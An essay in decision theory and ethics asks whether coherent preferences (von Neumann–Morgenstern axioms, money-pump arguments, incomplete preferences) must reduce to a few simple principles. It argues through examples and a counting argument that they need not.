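# Coherence and simplicity of values: must a consistent agent reduce what it cares about to a few principles?

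## The two claims and the terms they use

Philosophers and decision theorists have asked that an agent's values be coherent and simple. An agent here is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a machine. Its values are coherent if its preferences fit together well enough for a single scale of better and worse to represent them. They are simple if they follow from a few general principles. Some writers argue that an agent which thinks hard about what it values will end up with values that are both coherent and simple, and they often treat the simplicity as a consequence of the coherence. People who worry about advanced AI also discuss this claim, because a machine that simplified its values might end up with values its makers never intended.

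A value is context-dependent if its weight, and sometimes its direction, changes with the other features of the situation. For example, a schoolteacher might value honesty, loyalty and kindness in this way, without ever having written down which takes priority in which situation. When she marks exams, she is strictly honest, and a pupil's tears make no difference to the grade. When she plans a colleague's surprise party, she lies about it for a week. She would cover a friend's lessons without asking why, but she would not conceal the same friend's tampering with the school's records.

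Now suppose she is a reflective agent, meaning one that can examine and revise its own preferences. Reflection may not require her to change her values at all, or it may require her only to repair a few places where her preferences clash. Or it may require her to work out what honesty, loyalty and kindness were serving (the welfare of the people around her, say) and care about that instead. To do this is to systematize, which means replacing many particular values with fewer, more general ones of which the old values become special cases or approximations. The term comes from Richard Ngo (2023), who in *Value systematization* describes an agent coming to represent its existing values as instances of simpler values with a broader scope. An argument for repairing clashes is not necessarily an argument for systematizing, or vice versa.

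### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

To prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Many economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead think of them as judgements that explain choices.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) treats the things an agent compares as final outcomes, which are descriptions of the world that capture everything the agent cares about. If the teacher cares whether a lie appeared in a reference letter or in a party invitation, the two lies belong to different outcomes. Philosophers disagree about how finely an agent may split outcomes in this way, because without a limit any pattern of choice could count as consistent.

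A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities summing to one. A certain outcome is just a lottery with one entry. A utility function is an assignment of one number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. To get the expected number for a lottery, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

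EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to compare gambles by their average value. Suppose we assign numbers to outcomes only to show their order. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the order unchanged and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now beats the first.

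Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this problem by using lotteries to measure preferences. Suppose the teacher has sent an honest, lukewarm reference for a friend. The friend might get the job anyway (C), lose it and never learn why (B), or lose it and find out what the teacher wrote (A). The teacher prefers C to B and B to A. We give A the number 0 and C the number 1, then offer her a lottery between A and C and vary the chances until she likes it as much as B. If that takes a 3/4 chance of C, then B gets the number 3/4, because ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. Evidently she minds the damage to the friendship much more than the lost job. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well for A, B and C.

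### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent has a utility function of this kind if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, then it likes Z at least as much as X.
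- Independence: if the agent likes Y at least as much as X, it still does when each of them comes mixed with the same chance of some third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good, to the agent, as Y.

Each has its doubters. Completeness requires that a person be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it isn't obvious that a sensible person must be able to do this. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, though, completeness holds automatically, because the person has to choose something. Continuity implies that you would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. That sounds absurd, but people do take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

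The best-known problem for independence is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many people then switch to the gamble. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so an agent that satisfies independence would not switch. Plenty of people who see this still don't feel they have made a mistake.

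Preferences are coherent if they satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes and the lotteries over them, preferences are coherent if and only if some utility function represents them. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof from axioms to numbers repeats what the teacher did with the 3/4. It starts with the best and worst outcomes. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Independence lets us swap each outcome in a lottery for its matching mixture without changing how good the lottery is. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

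The proof in the opposite direction is easier and matters more here. An agent can assign any numbers to outcomes and rank lotteries by their expected value. Any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. When a worse and a better lottery are mixed, raising the chance of the better one from 0 to 1 moves the expected value through every number in between, which gives continuity. Mixing the same chance of Z into both sides of a comparison adds the same amount to each, which gives independence. Since *any* numbers will do, an agent can satisfy all four axioms whatever it values and however complicated its assignment of numbers is.

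The theorem concerns only representation, and its premises and conclusion don't involve trades, losses or exploitation. It also leaves open what the numbers are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some philosophers take utility to measure something real, such as strength of desire, while others take it to be a convenient summary of preferences, a view common among contemporary economists. If it is a summary, calling someone's utility function simple describes a pattern in her preferences and doesn't imply that anything in her head is simple.

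### The coherence claim and the simplicity claim

With these terms in place, the two claims can stand apart.

*The coherence claim:* a suitable series of offers can lead an agent without coherent preferences into choices that are worse by its own lights.

*The simplicity claim:* coherent preferences must follow from a few general principles.

The usual argument for the coherence claim is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Making all the trades is one kind of dominated choice, meaning a choice that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Gustafsson's book defends the axioms at length on roughly these grounds.

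Written out in full, the argument that joins the two claims goes something like this:

1. A suitable series of offers can lead an agent without coherent preferences into dominated choices.
2. A reflective agent will get rid of whatever exposes it to dominated choices.
3. So a reflective agent will come to have coherent preferences.
4. Coherent preferences must follow from a few general principles.
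5. So a reflective agent will systematize its values.

The argument has two versions, one about what rationality requires and one about what clever agents will in fact do. Gustafsson argues for requirements of rationality, so the second version needs the further premise that clever agents will meet those requirements. In both versions, line 4 is the simplicity claim, and it does not follow from lines 1 to 3.

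I suspect

 that line 4 gets its appeal from the theorem. A coherent agent has one utility function, so it is natural to picture it as pursuing one thing, and a short step further makes that thing a single principle. But a function that gives separate, unrelated numbers to ten thousand outcomes is still one function. The vocabulary doesn't help either. When utilitarians speak of utility they mean welfare, which is a particular thing to value, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a number that records preferences of any kind.

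Ngo remarks that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their tastes in food. Someone who can rank every dish on a menu, and every gamble between dishes, may have perfectly coherent preferences without any general principles behind them.

A simple rule can also produce incoherent preferences. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Suppose the academic's only rule is to take the more prestigious of two posts unless the other pays at least $1,000 more. The academic then prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full, so the preferences form a cycle.

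### Four things called consistency

Part of the confusion comes from the word "consistent", which people apply to at least four different things.

In the narrowest sense, which Michael Zhao uses in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, a set of moral principles is consistent if it generates no contradictions. His example of inconsistency is Sartre's student, who has equally strong duties to join the resistance and to stay at home with his mother, and may conclude both that he should go and that he should not.

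Preferences can be intransitive without being contradictory. The academic can, at one time, prefer the full professorship to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. If anything is wrong with her preferences, it has to do with what happens when she acts on them.

Another kind of consistency is treating like cases alike. Zhao writes that if I judge Tom harshly for breaking a promise to a friend, I must judge Jane equally harshly for the same thing, other relevant factors being equal. Someone who is always harder on Jane fails this test but may still have transitive and complete preferences. The academic passes it because she applies the same rule to every pair of jobs, yet her preferences form a cycle.

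Finally, people sometimes call a set of values inconsistent when they only mean that it lacks a unified theory. W. D. Ross held that there are many kinds of moral duty with no deeper principle underlying them. Someone can accept this view without contradicting herself, having cyclic preferences or treating like cases differently, so lacking a unified theory is not in itself an inconsistency.

Zhao keeps the vocabulary apart by listing consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth as three separate virtues of a moral theory. Philosophers who prize all three will sometimes give up firm judgements about particular cases to get them. (Zhao thinks this makes most sense if there are moral facts for the theory to match.)

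### Why like cases do not guarantee a short rule

The consequence of treating like cases alike is easy to overrate. If the same features always receive the same verdict, then there is some function from features to verdicts, which we could in principle write out as a table.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who judges an action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. A table that gives a verdict for every combination of these three yes-or-no features has eight rows. With twenty features, it has 1,048,576. An agent that follows such a table always treats like cases alike, but whether anything much shorter would give the same verdicts depends on whether the verdicts form a pattern.

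Moral generalists, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), think morality is best understood through principles, and moral particularists deny it. Particularists point to exceptions to principles, and to exceptions to those exceptions. One popular reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls the argument from supervenience, is that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so there must be true principles without exceptions. Even if this is right, such a principle might be no more than a table of cases and verdicts. Generalists themselves disagree about whether there are many principles or one.

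John McDowell went further, suggesting that the things we call kind, for example, may have nothing in common that anyone could state without using evaluative words. Pekka Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* examines at length the passage where he suggests this. Väyrynen points out that the claim is stronger than saying the pattern is too complicated to write down, and he finds no direct argument for it in the literature. A critic of the simplicity claim doesn't need McDowell's stronger claim, because it is enough that a pattern exists and is long.

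The rule about like cases can be read more strictly. Shelly Kagan objects to "dangling distinctions", which we treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why. On this view, the teacher can't treat party lies and exam lies differently just because she cares about the difference; she needs a deeper reason. This requirement pushes towards fewer principles, but it isn't part of the basic rule about like cases.

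### Five things called simplicity

"Simple" is no easier to define. Zhao calls a theory simple if it has few principles and few basic moral concepts. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics each have one foundational principle, so both score very highly on this definition.

The number of principles is a poor guide to length, though. "Do whatever this book prescribes" is one principle, but stating it in full requires the book. Description length accounts for this because it is the number of bits in the shortest specification of a utility function or ranking in a given language. The choice of language matters a lot. Ngo suggests judging the simplicity of a value relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, and notes that it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. The teacher can specify kindness in one word, but a machine with no such concept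 might need an enormous specification.

A value's breadth of scope is also distinct from its simplicity. Caring about acquiring money is narrower than caring about acquiring resources, but Ngo allows that the narrower value may be simpler to represent.

A utility function is separable if we can compute it by scoring parts of an outcome independently and adding the scores. A separable function can be very long, for instance if ten thousand features each carry an arbitrary weight, and some short functions are not separable. Suppose the teacher gives a reference letter 1 if it is both honest and kind, and 0 otherwise. No separate scores for honesty and kindness add up to that, because honesty adds 1 to a kind letter but nothing to an unkind one. The independence axiom allows this function, because the axiom applies to outcomes on different tickets, only one of which comes up. The parts of a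 single outcome occur together, and a coherent agent can let them interact in any way.

Explanatory depth, the last of Zhao's virtues, depends on how far removed the basic principles are from particular cases. "Never lie" is short, but it is so close to the cases it covers that it hardly explains why any given lie was wrong. The principle of utility is much further removed from them, and its defenders think it does explain why.

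### What systematizing adds to coherence

Ngo's definition of systematization combines simplicity with breadth. He describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving the values and goals one already has. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which he thinks appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Someone may begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. If the teacher changed in this way, she might raise a pupil's exam mark because the pupil was crying. She would keep her old value only as an approximation of her new one, and would depart from it wherever the approximation failed.

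One reader of Ngo's essay objected that if you value X, Y and Z for their own sakes, discovering some W that would generate all three gives you no reason to start caring about W instead. Ngo replied in the discussion that agents will systematize their values insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as their picture of the world is incomplete and they value having well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations.

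A liking for simplicity is not among the four axioms. The wish for well-defined preferences is close to the completeness axiom, and Ngo has a point here, since the teacher probably has no settled view about many of the conflicts she could face. But she could settle them in more than one way. Another reader suggested that someone with two clashing rules could add a special case, "in this situation, X wins over Y", and compared this to how chess experts' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as the experts improve. A teacher who resolved her conflicts this way could end up with complete preferences and a longer list of values than she started with.

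## What money-pump and dominance arguments show

### The cyclic pump

The simplest money pump exploits the academic whose preferences run in a circle. Call the full professorship A, the associate professorship B and the assistant professorship C. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She already has an offer of A when the dean, who knows all this, suggests that he could let her have C instead for a dollar. She pays. For another dollar he exchanges C for B, and for a third he exchanges B for A. She now has the post she began with and three dollars less. (In *Money-Pump Arguments* the dean charges $20 a time, and he is only getting started.)

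For this to count against her preferences, several things have to be true besides the cycle itself:

- She prefers more money to less, other things being equal.
- Each preference is strong enough to survive the price. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X with some small loss attached. Otherwise she could escape by never preferring to pay.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
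- At each offer she takes whichever option she prefers.
- She knows in advance every offer the dean will make. If she didn't, her loss might only show that he knew more than she did.

However, an agent who knows which offers are coming can reason backwards from the last one. If she ever held B, she would pay to get back to A. Accepting B therefore means ending up back at A with three dollars less, and she prefers C to that. So she pays one dollar for C and stops there, and she has not been exploited, because she likes this post better than the one she started with.

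Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment at the start. The dean now offers her this series:

1. Pay a dollar to keep A, and the dean goes away. Otherwise go on.
2. Take B. Otherwise go on.
3. Choose between C and A.

She could have A for nothing by going on twice and then choosing it. But at step 3 she would choose C, so step 2 is in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Step 1 is therefore in effect a choice between B and A less a dollar, and she pays the dollar. Foresight protected her from the original pump, but here it leads her to lose money. Gustafsson adds more rounds to raise the price above a million dollars.

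This order of offers has another advantage. Backward reasoning often requires an agent to trust that she would choose sensibly even after making a mistake, and it isn't clear that she should. In this series, she concludes at every step that she should stop, so she never has to rely on what she would do after a mistake.

### Sticking to a plan

She might decide at the outset to refuse every offer and keep A. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even where you would choose differently if you hadn't adopted it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as responses to the money-pump argument.

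In the simplest version, she reaches step 3 preferring C to A and takes A anyway. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already include everything she cares about, so she would be choosing what she likes less overall. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she escapes the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what he thinks she should do. If the plan instead prevents her from choosing C, she has an option that wasn't in the dean's series, and the dean could charge her for it. She might also come to care about keeping to plans for its own sake, which raises the question of how finely she may describe her options. Gustafsson thinks this preference would be irrational, because her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply once she reaches the later step.

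Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), takes the main objection to be that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against your later preferences, and he doesn't accept it. Who is right depends largely on what counts as a preference. If preferences include everything the agent considers when choosing, Gustafsson is right almost by definition. If the academic can consider yesterday's decision separately from her preferences, she can keep A without being confused. Even then, she has to pick which plan to be resolute about, and for that she needs a way of choosing among all three posts at once, which she can't get from her cyclic preferences.

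### The pump for incomplete preferences

An agent can also violate the axioms by having too few preferences. Suppose the village school near her parents offers the schoolteacher a job with a $200 signing bonus (A+). Call the same job with a $100 bonus A. A school abroad also offers her a job with a $100 bonus (B). She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B.

Gustafsson calls her attitude a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out. It differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent between A and B, adding $100 to one of them would make her prefer it. Even if preferences are only dispositions to choose, she can show a gap by sometimes taking B over A+ and sometimes taking A over B, but never taking A over A+.

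In the obvious pump, she holds A+ and somebody offers her B in exchange. She has nothing against the trade, so she may accept. Then he offers her A for B, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with the village job and half the bonus.

Her preferences allow her to make both trades but don't require her to make either. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, a paper about building AI systems that treat some acts as forbidden whatever the benefits, concludes that the most anyone can show is that agents with incomplete preferences might make dominated choices, not that they must.

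Gustafsson thinks he can show more, in two stages. He first argues for a rule of caution, that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if going on might leave her with something worse and can't get her anything she prefers. He reasons that making both trades is irrational, so at least one of them must be a mistake. Trading B for A isn't a mistake, because A+ is gone by then and she doesn't prefer B to A. So the mistake was giving up A+. What she does later can't make an earlier choice irrational, so giving up A+ was a mistake even if she would have kept B.

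Now he exploits the caution. The teacher faces four steps:

1. Take the village job with a $100 bonus (A), or go on.
2. Take the village job with no bonus, or go on.
3. Take the job abroad with a $100 bonus (B), or go on.
4. Choose between the village job with a $200 bonus (A+) and the job abroad with no bonus.

At step 4 she might choose either. Going on at step 3 could therefore cost her the bonus on the job abroad and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so her cautious rule requires her to take B. This means that at step 2 she is comparing B with the village job without a bonus, and again she might choose either. Going on at step 1 could therefore leave her in the village with no bonus and can't get her anything she prefers to A, so she takes A. She loses the $100 she could have had by going on to the end and choosing A+, and this time her own rule required it.

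This argument is ingenious, but Gustafsson lists ten assumptions it depends on. The most important is that only the options still available can affect whether a choice is rational.

### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks no theorem proves that an agent will make dominated choices unless it maximizes expected utility, although people who write about advanced AI often appeal to such "coherence theorems". He has a stake in the question, because his proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on preferential gaps.

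Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about dominated choices. Wald proved that a policy for acting on observations escapes domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be a reason to make them so. Money-pump arguments differ in that they reach their conclusions only with substantive assumptions, such as Gustafsson's ten, which people can reasonably reject.

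In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to why anyone should care about expected utility, Eliezer Yudkowsky points to Wald's theorem as the real argument. In a footnote, he describes his own demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

Thornley also argues that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already declined. Suppose the teacher gives up A+ for B. When she is then offered A, she refuses it because it is worse than A+. She keeps B, which she doesn't regard as worse than anything she could have had.

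The policy also works in the four-step series. If she declines B at step 3, the policy rules out taking the job abroad without its bonus at step 4, so she takes A+. If she declines A at step 1, it rules out taking the village job with no bonus at step 2. So if she goes on at step 1, she will end up with either A+ or B. Neither is worse than A and one is better, so the same caution that made her lose money now leads her to go on.

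The policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. She passes up an option only if a later option is no worse, and she can take the later option when she reaches it. The policy forbids only options worse than the one she passed up. If she preferred a forbidden option to the later option, then by transitivity the later option would also be worse than the one she passed up, but it isn't. The resolute academic, by contrast, has to take A while preferring C.

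Gustafsson considers a similar policy: you follow your plan as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He grants that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. The teacher's reason for not planning to end up abroad without a bonus was presumably that she could have had the bonus. By step 4 she can't, so it is unclear why taking the job without it would be irrational.

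He may be right about that, but the teacher can avoid the loss just by following the policy, even if it isn't compulsory, and she loses nothing by following it. Gustafsson holds that the rule of caution applies even if she is certain how she will choose later, but it is hard to see what she would need to be cautious about in that case.

### The answers Thornley received

A trader can't always swap incomparable goods in whichever direction suits him. An agent can have no preference for keeping B without being willing to give it up on every occasion, and she follows the policy in deciding when to refuse.

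The answer that deserves more attention is that an agent with incomplete preferences can miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. Wentworth had written four years earlier that such an agent needn't be making a mistake. He and Lorell now argue that it is, because it could contract with itself or modify itself to acquire more complete preferences that do better even by the standards of the original ones.

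For example, the agent might be like two people, Ann and Ben, who must both consent to any trade. In one possible trade, Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 1. In another, the reverse is true. Each vetoes the trade that hurts them, so neither trade happens. But if the two trades are equally likely to come up, and Ann and Ben agree beforehand to accept whichever does, each can expect to gain 1.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds with several theorems and rejects the claim that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Some of the disagreement is about what an agent with gaps is like inside. If it consists of two parties whose interests can be given numbers, leaving such contracts unsigned does look wasteful. But the teacher may simply have no view about how the village compares with living abroad, in which case there is no Ann or Ben to compensate.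 In any case, such a contract would fill in missing preferences but wouldn't make the resulting set shorter to describe.

### The other axioms

The example of the teacher's two jobs also matters for Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. His argument against cycles still applies, because it doesn't assume completeness.

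Yudkowsky turns a version of Allais's puzzle into a simple money pump against people who violate independence. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they play, and a switch determines whether they would get the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the safe option. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it to the risky one, since that gives them a 45% chance of $5 million overall. If the toss lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back. This pump only works on people who don't look ahead, since anyone who foresaw the second payment would leave the switch alone. Gustafsson has a version meant for agents with foresight.

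The argument for continuity is the weakest of the four. Gustafsson calls it almost a money pump, because the exploiter has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up. He mentions a rule that ranks lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and breaks ties by their chances of the next worst. An agent who follows this rule satisfies the other three axioms and cannot be pumped into a certain loss.

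The force of a money-pump argument also depends on what counts as a loss. Barrington imagines a man who has an absolute duty not to kill but is permitted to accept a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at a woman, with one chamber in a hundred loaded. Pulling the trigger will kill her but prevent many other deaths if the loaded chamber is up, and will only frighten her otherwise. If he knew which chamber was up, he ought not to pull, whichever it was. Since he doesn't know, he ought to pull, which violates independence. Perhaps a clever series of offers could leave this man with less valuable outcomes than he might have had. Barrington argues that he wouldn't be worse off by his own standards, because he never judged his acts by outcomes alone.

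### Trading one good for another

Dominance arguments don't always need an exploiter. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained no oranges, so she is worse off if she likes apples at all, however much she values oranges.

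The same reasoning applies when lives are at stake. Suppose a hospital pays $5 million to save one patient and refuses to save others at $1 million each. With the same money, it could save five people instead of one. People find this kind of calculation distasteful. Yudkowsky cites an experiment from 2000 in which most subjects got angry at a hospital administrator for even considering whether to spend $1 million on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. But those needs may include equipment that also saves lives.

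If the administrator saves as many people as his budget allows, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, at least when no single option is too large for the budget. He needn't have a price in mind. If he accepts every option under $500,000 a life and rejects every option over $600,000, and nothing falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

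The argument assumes that the lives count equally, as Yudkowsky says explicitly. Suppose the expensive patient is ten years old and the others are seventy, and the hospital values a child's life at five times an old person's. Then moving the money gains nothing, and if the hospital values the child even more, moving it is a loss. The argument still has some force, because the hospital could be inconsistent in other ways. If it gives up eight old people to save two children in one ward, and gives up two children to save four old people in another, reversing both choices would save four more old people and just as many children. But the more distinctions the hospital draws between patients, the less the argument constrains it. If every patient is in a separate category, moving the money always sacrifices someone whom no other patient can replace, and we can judge whether the hospital made a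 mistake only by its own ranking.

The argument in the $5 million case therefore depends on a view about what matters. Someone who already thinks that lives count equally will be moved by the four extra survivors. They didn't get that view from coherence, and Yudkowsky is clear that valuing all lives equally is a separate philosophy.

### Consistent rankings without constant rates

A coherent agent needs a single consistent ranking of the whole bundles of goods it might end up with. Within that ranking, the rate at which it would trade one good for another can vary a great deal. Yudkowsky's examples can suggest otherwise because they use fixed prices, such as two apples to an orange.

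Suppose the teacher values her week at the number of hours she spends with friends multiplied by the number she spends on work she enjoys:

V = f × w

With 2 hours of friendship and 8 of work, V is 16. Another hour with friends would add 8 and another hour of work would add 2, so an extra friendship hour is worth about four work hours. With 8 hours of friendship and 2 of work, an extra friendship hour is worth about a quarter of a work hour. The exchange rate between them differs by a factor of sixteen, although her utility function is the same short formula in both cases.

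A trader cannot exploit this. At (2, 8) she will give up two hours of work for one with friends, which takes her to (3, 6) and raises V from 16 to 18. If he offers the same trade again, she refuses, because (4, 4) would lower V to 16. Every trade she accepts raises V, so no series of them can bring her back to where she started, let alone with less money.

She can still look a lot like Alice from the outside. Suppose she has (2, 8) one week and (8, 2) the next, and can't move hours between weeks. In the first week she gives up two work hours for one friendship hour, and in the second she gives up two friendship hours for one work hour. Each week goes from 16 to 18, even though her fortnightly total falls from ten hours of each to nine. The trades would look wasteful to someone who counted only total hours, but an hour with friends is worth more to her in a week when she hardly sees them,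 which is consistent with the dominance argument.

### The price of removing a cycle

The cyclic pump still looks like a good reason for the academic to change. But Carlsmith disputes the frequent suggestion in money-pump arguments that the change is free, or even profitable, because she only has to stop losing money. Whichever option she settles on, she goes against one of her preferences, because she prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. These were her real preferences, and she may care about each of them more than she cares about a dollar.

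She could also become coherent in several ways. Leaving ties aside, three options have six consistent orderings, and any of them would stop the dean. Three of the six overturn only one preference in her cycle: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Carlsmith points out that she would be glad of the extra dollar whichever agent she became, but she isn't any of them yet, and the dollar gives her no reason to pick one over another. She could choose at random, but she would still lose something she cared about.

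Carlsmith also doubts that the losses amount to much in practice. People rarely trade in a perfect circle, and someone who wanted more money or influence might gain more by practising public speaking than by removing cycles from their preferences. He imagines a person who would rather keep a cycle than accept the repugnant conclusion, a disputed result about very large populations. This person roughly estimates the losses from the cycle and isn't bothered by them.

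Gustafsson replies that the size of the loss doesn't matter, because any payment for something she could have kept for free is a sign that her preferences are irrational, just as a small contradiction is still a contradiction. That seems a fair reply if the question is what rationality requires, but it helps much less in predicting what a clever agent will do. Such an agent would compare the losses it expects with what it would give up by changing its preferences. If offers like the dean's are rare and it cares a lot about those preferences, it might reasonably keep them.

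Carlsmith does think cyclic preferences face strong objections that don't involve money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Compare an even chance of apples or pears with an even chance of oranges or grapes. Apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes, so the first lottery seems better. But grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears, so the second seems better too. Someone with these preferences can't choose between the lotteries by comparing outcomes in pairs, and many other ordinary ways of reasoning would probably fail too.

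Suppose all of this persuades the academic to reverse her preference for C over A. The dean then can't exploit her, whether she reversed it because she found a general principle about prestige and pay or because she decided that this one comparison is an exception.

Gustafsson comes closest to demanding brevity in his book when he discusses completeness. Nobody could store a separate preference for every possible pair of options, so he says an agent only needs a way to work out each preference when needed, as a calculator can add any two numbers with a relatively small algorithm. But an algorithm that looks up two options' scores and picks the higher is also small, however long the list of scores is. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are conditions on how preferences between options fit together, not on how many principles lie behind those preferences or how general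 the principles are.

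## Coherent preferences that no short rule describes

Ten yes/no features, such as whether a letter was honest, whether a friend got the job, and whether it rained on the party, can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. If we write each outcome on a card and shuffle the cards, we can treat the order of the deck as an agent's ranking, with the best outcome on top.

These values are coherent, though nobody would want them. The ranking is complete because, of any two cards, one lies above the other. It is transitive because if one card lies above a second, and the second above a third, the first also lies above the third. To extend the ranking to lotteries, we can number the cards from 0 at the bottom to 1,023 at the top and have the agent prefer the lottery with the higher expected number. This satisfies all four axioms, as it would with any other assignment of numbers. A trader can't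 money-pump the agent, because every swap the agent accepts moves it up the deck.

Beveridge and Calaway (2018), in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters*, turn rankings into numbers in the same way. In one of their examples, a shopper most likes to come home with burgers and buns (3), then with only burgers (2), then with neither (1), and least of all with only buns (0). Suppose she has to decide about the buns before she knows whether the shop has burgers, and the chance that it has them is p. Buying the buns has an expected value of 3p, and leaving them has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so she should buy them if p is above one half.

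### Counting the rankings

The 1,024 cards can be ranked in 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1 ways, which is about 2⁸⁷⁶⁹. A description is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings shorter than 1,000 bits. Each string describes at most one ranking, so at most about one ranking in 2⁷⁷⁶⁹ has a description that short, and 2⁷⁷⁶⁹ has 2,339 digits. Fewer than one ranking in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than the full 8,769.

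This count does not depend on the language. We could invent a language with a one-bit name for our favourite ranking, but then no other ranking could have that name.

The description of a shuffled deck takes about 1,100 bytes, as much as a couple of paragraphs of plain text, which is short by a computer's standards. But the length grows quickly with the number of features. A typical ranking takes about 2.4 megabytes with twenty features and 3.8 gigabytes with thirty.

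Nearly all these rankings are also context-dependent. The shopper wants buns only if she has burgers, but she wants burgers either way. In the deck, each feature has 512 pairs of cards that differ only in that feature. For the feature to be always welcome or always unwelcome, the agent would have to prefer the card with it in all 512 pairs or the card without it in all 512, which is as unlikely as 512 coin tosses all landing the same way. How the agent ranks the combinations within a group of features usually depends on the other features too. Beveridge and Calaway cite a theorem by Hodge and TerHaar that, as the number of features grows, the chance approaches 1 that a random ranking has this dependence for every group short of the full set.

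Such preferences can cause trouble in a referendum. A voter may want a new stadium only if the city also sponsors a team, but she has to vote on the two proposals separately. According to work that Beveridge and Calaway cite, the result can then be every voter's least favourite. This can happen even if all the voters are coherent, because they vote on the proposals one at a time.

### Possible values and actual values

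The simplicity claim is about what coherent preferences *must* be like, so a single exception refutes it, and the deck example provides an enormous number. The fact that most possible rankings are complicated does not by itself show that real agents probably have complicated values.

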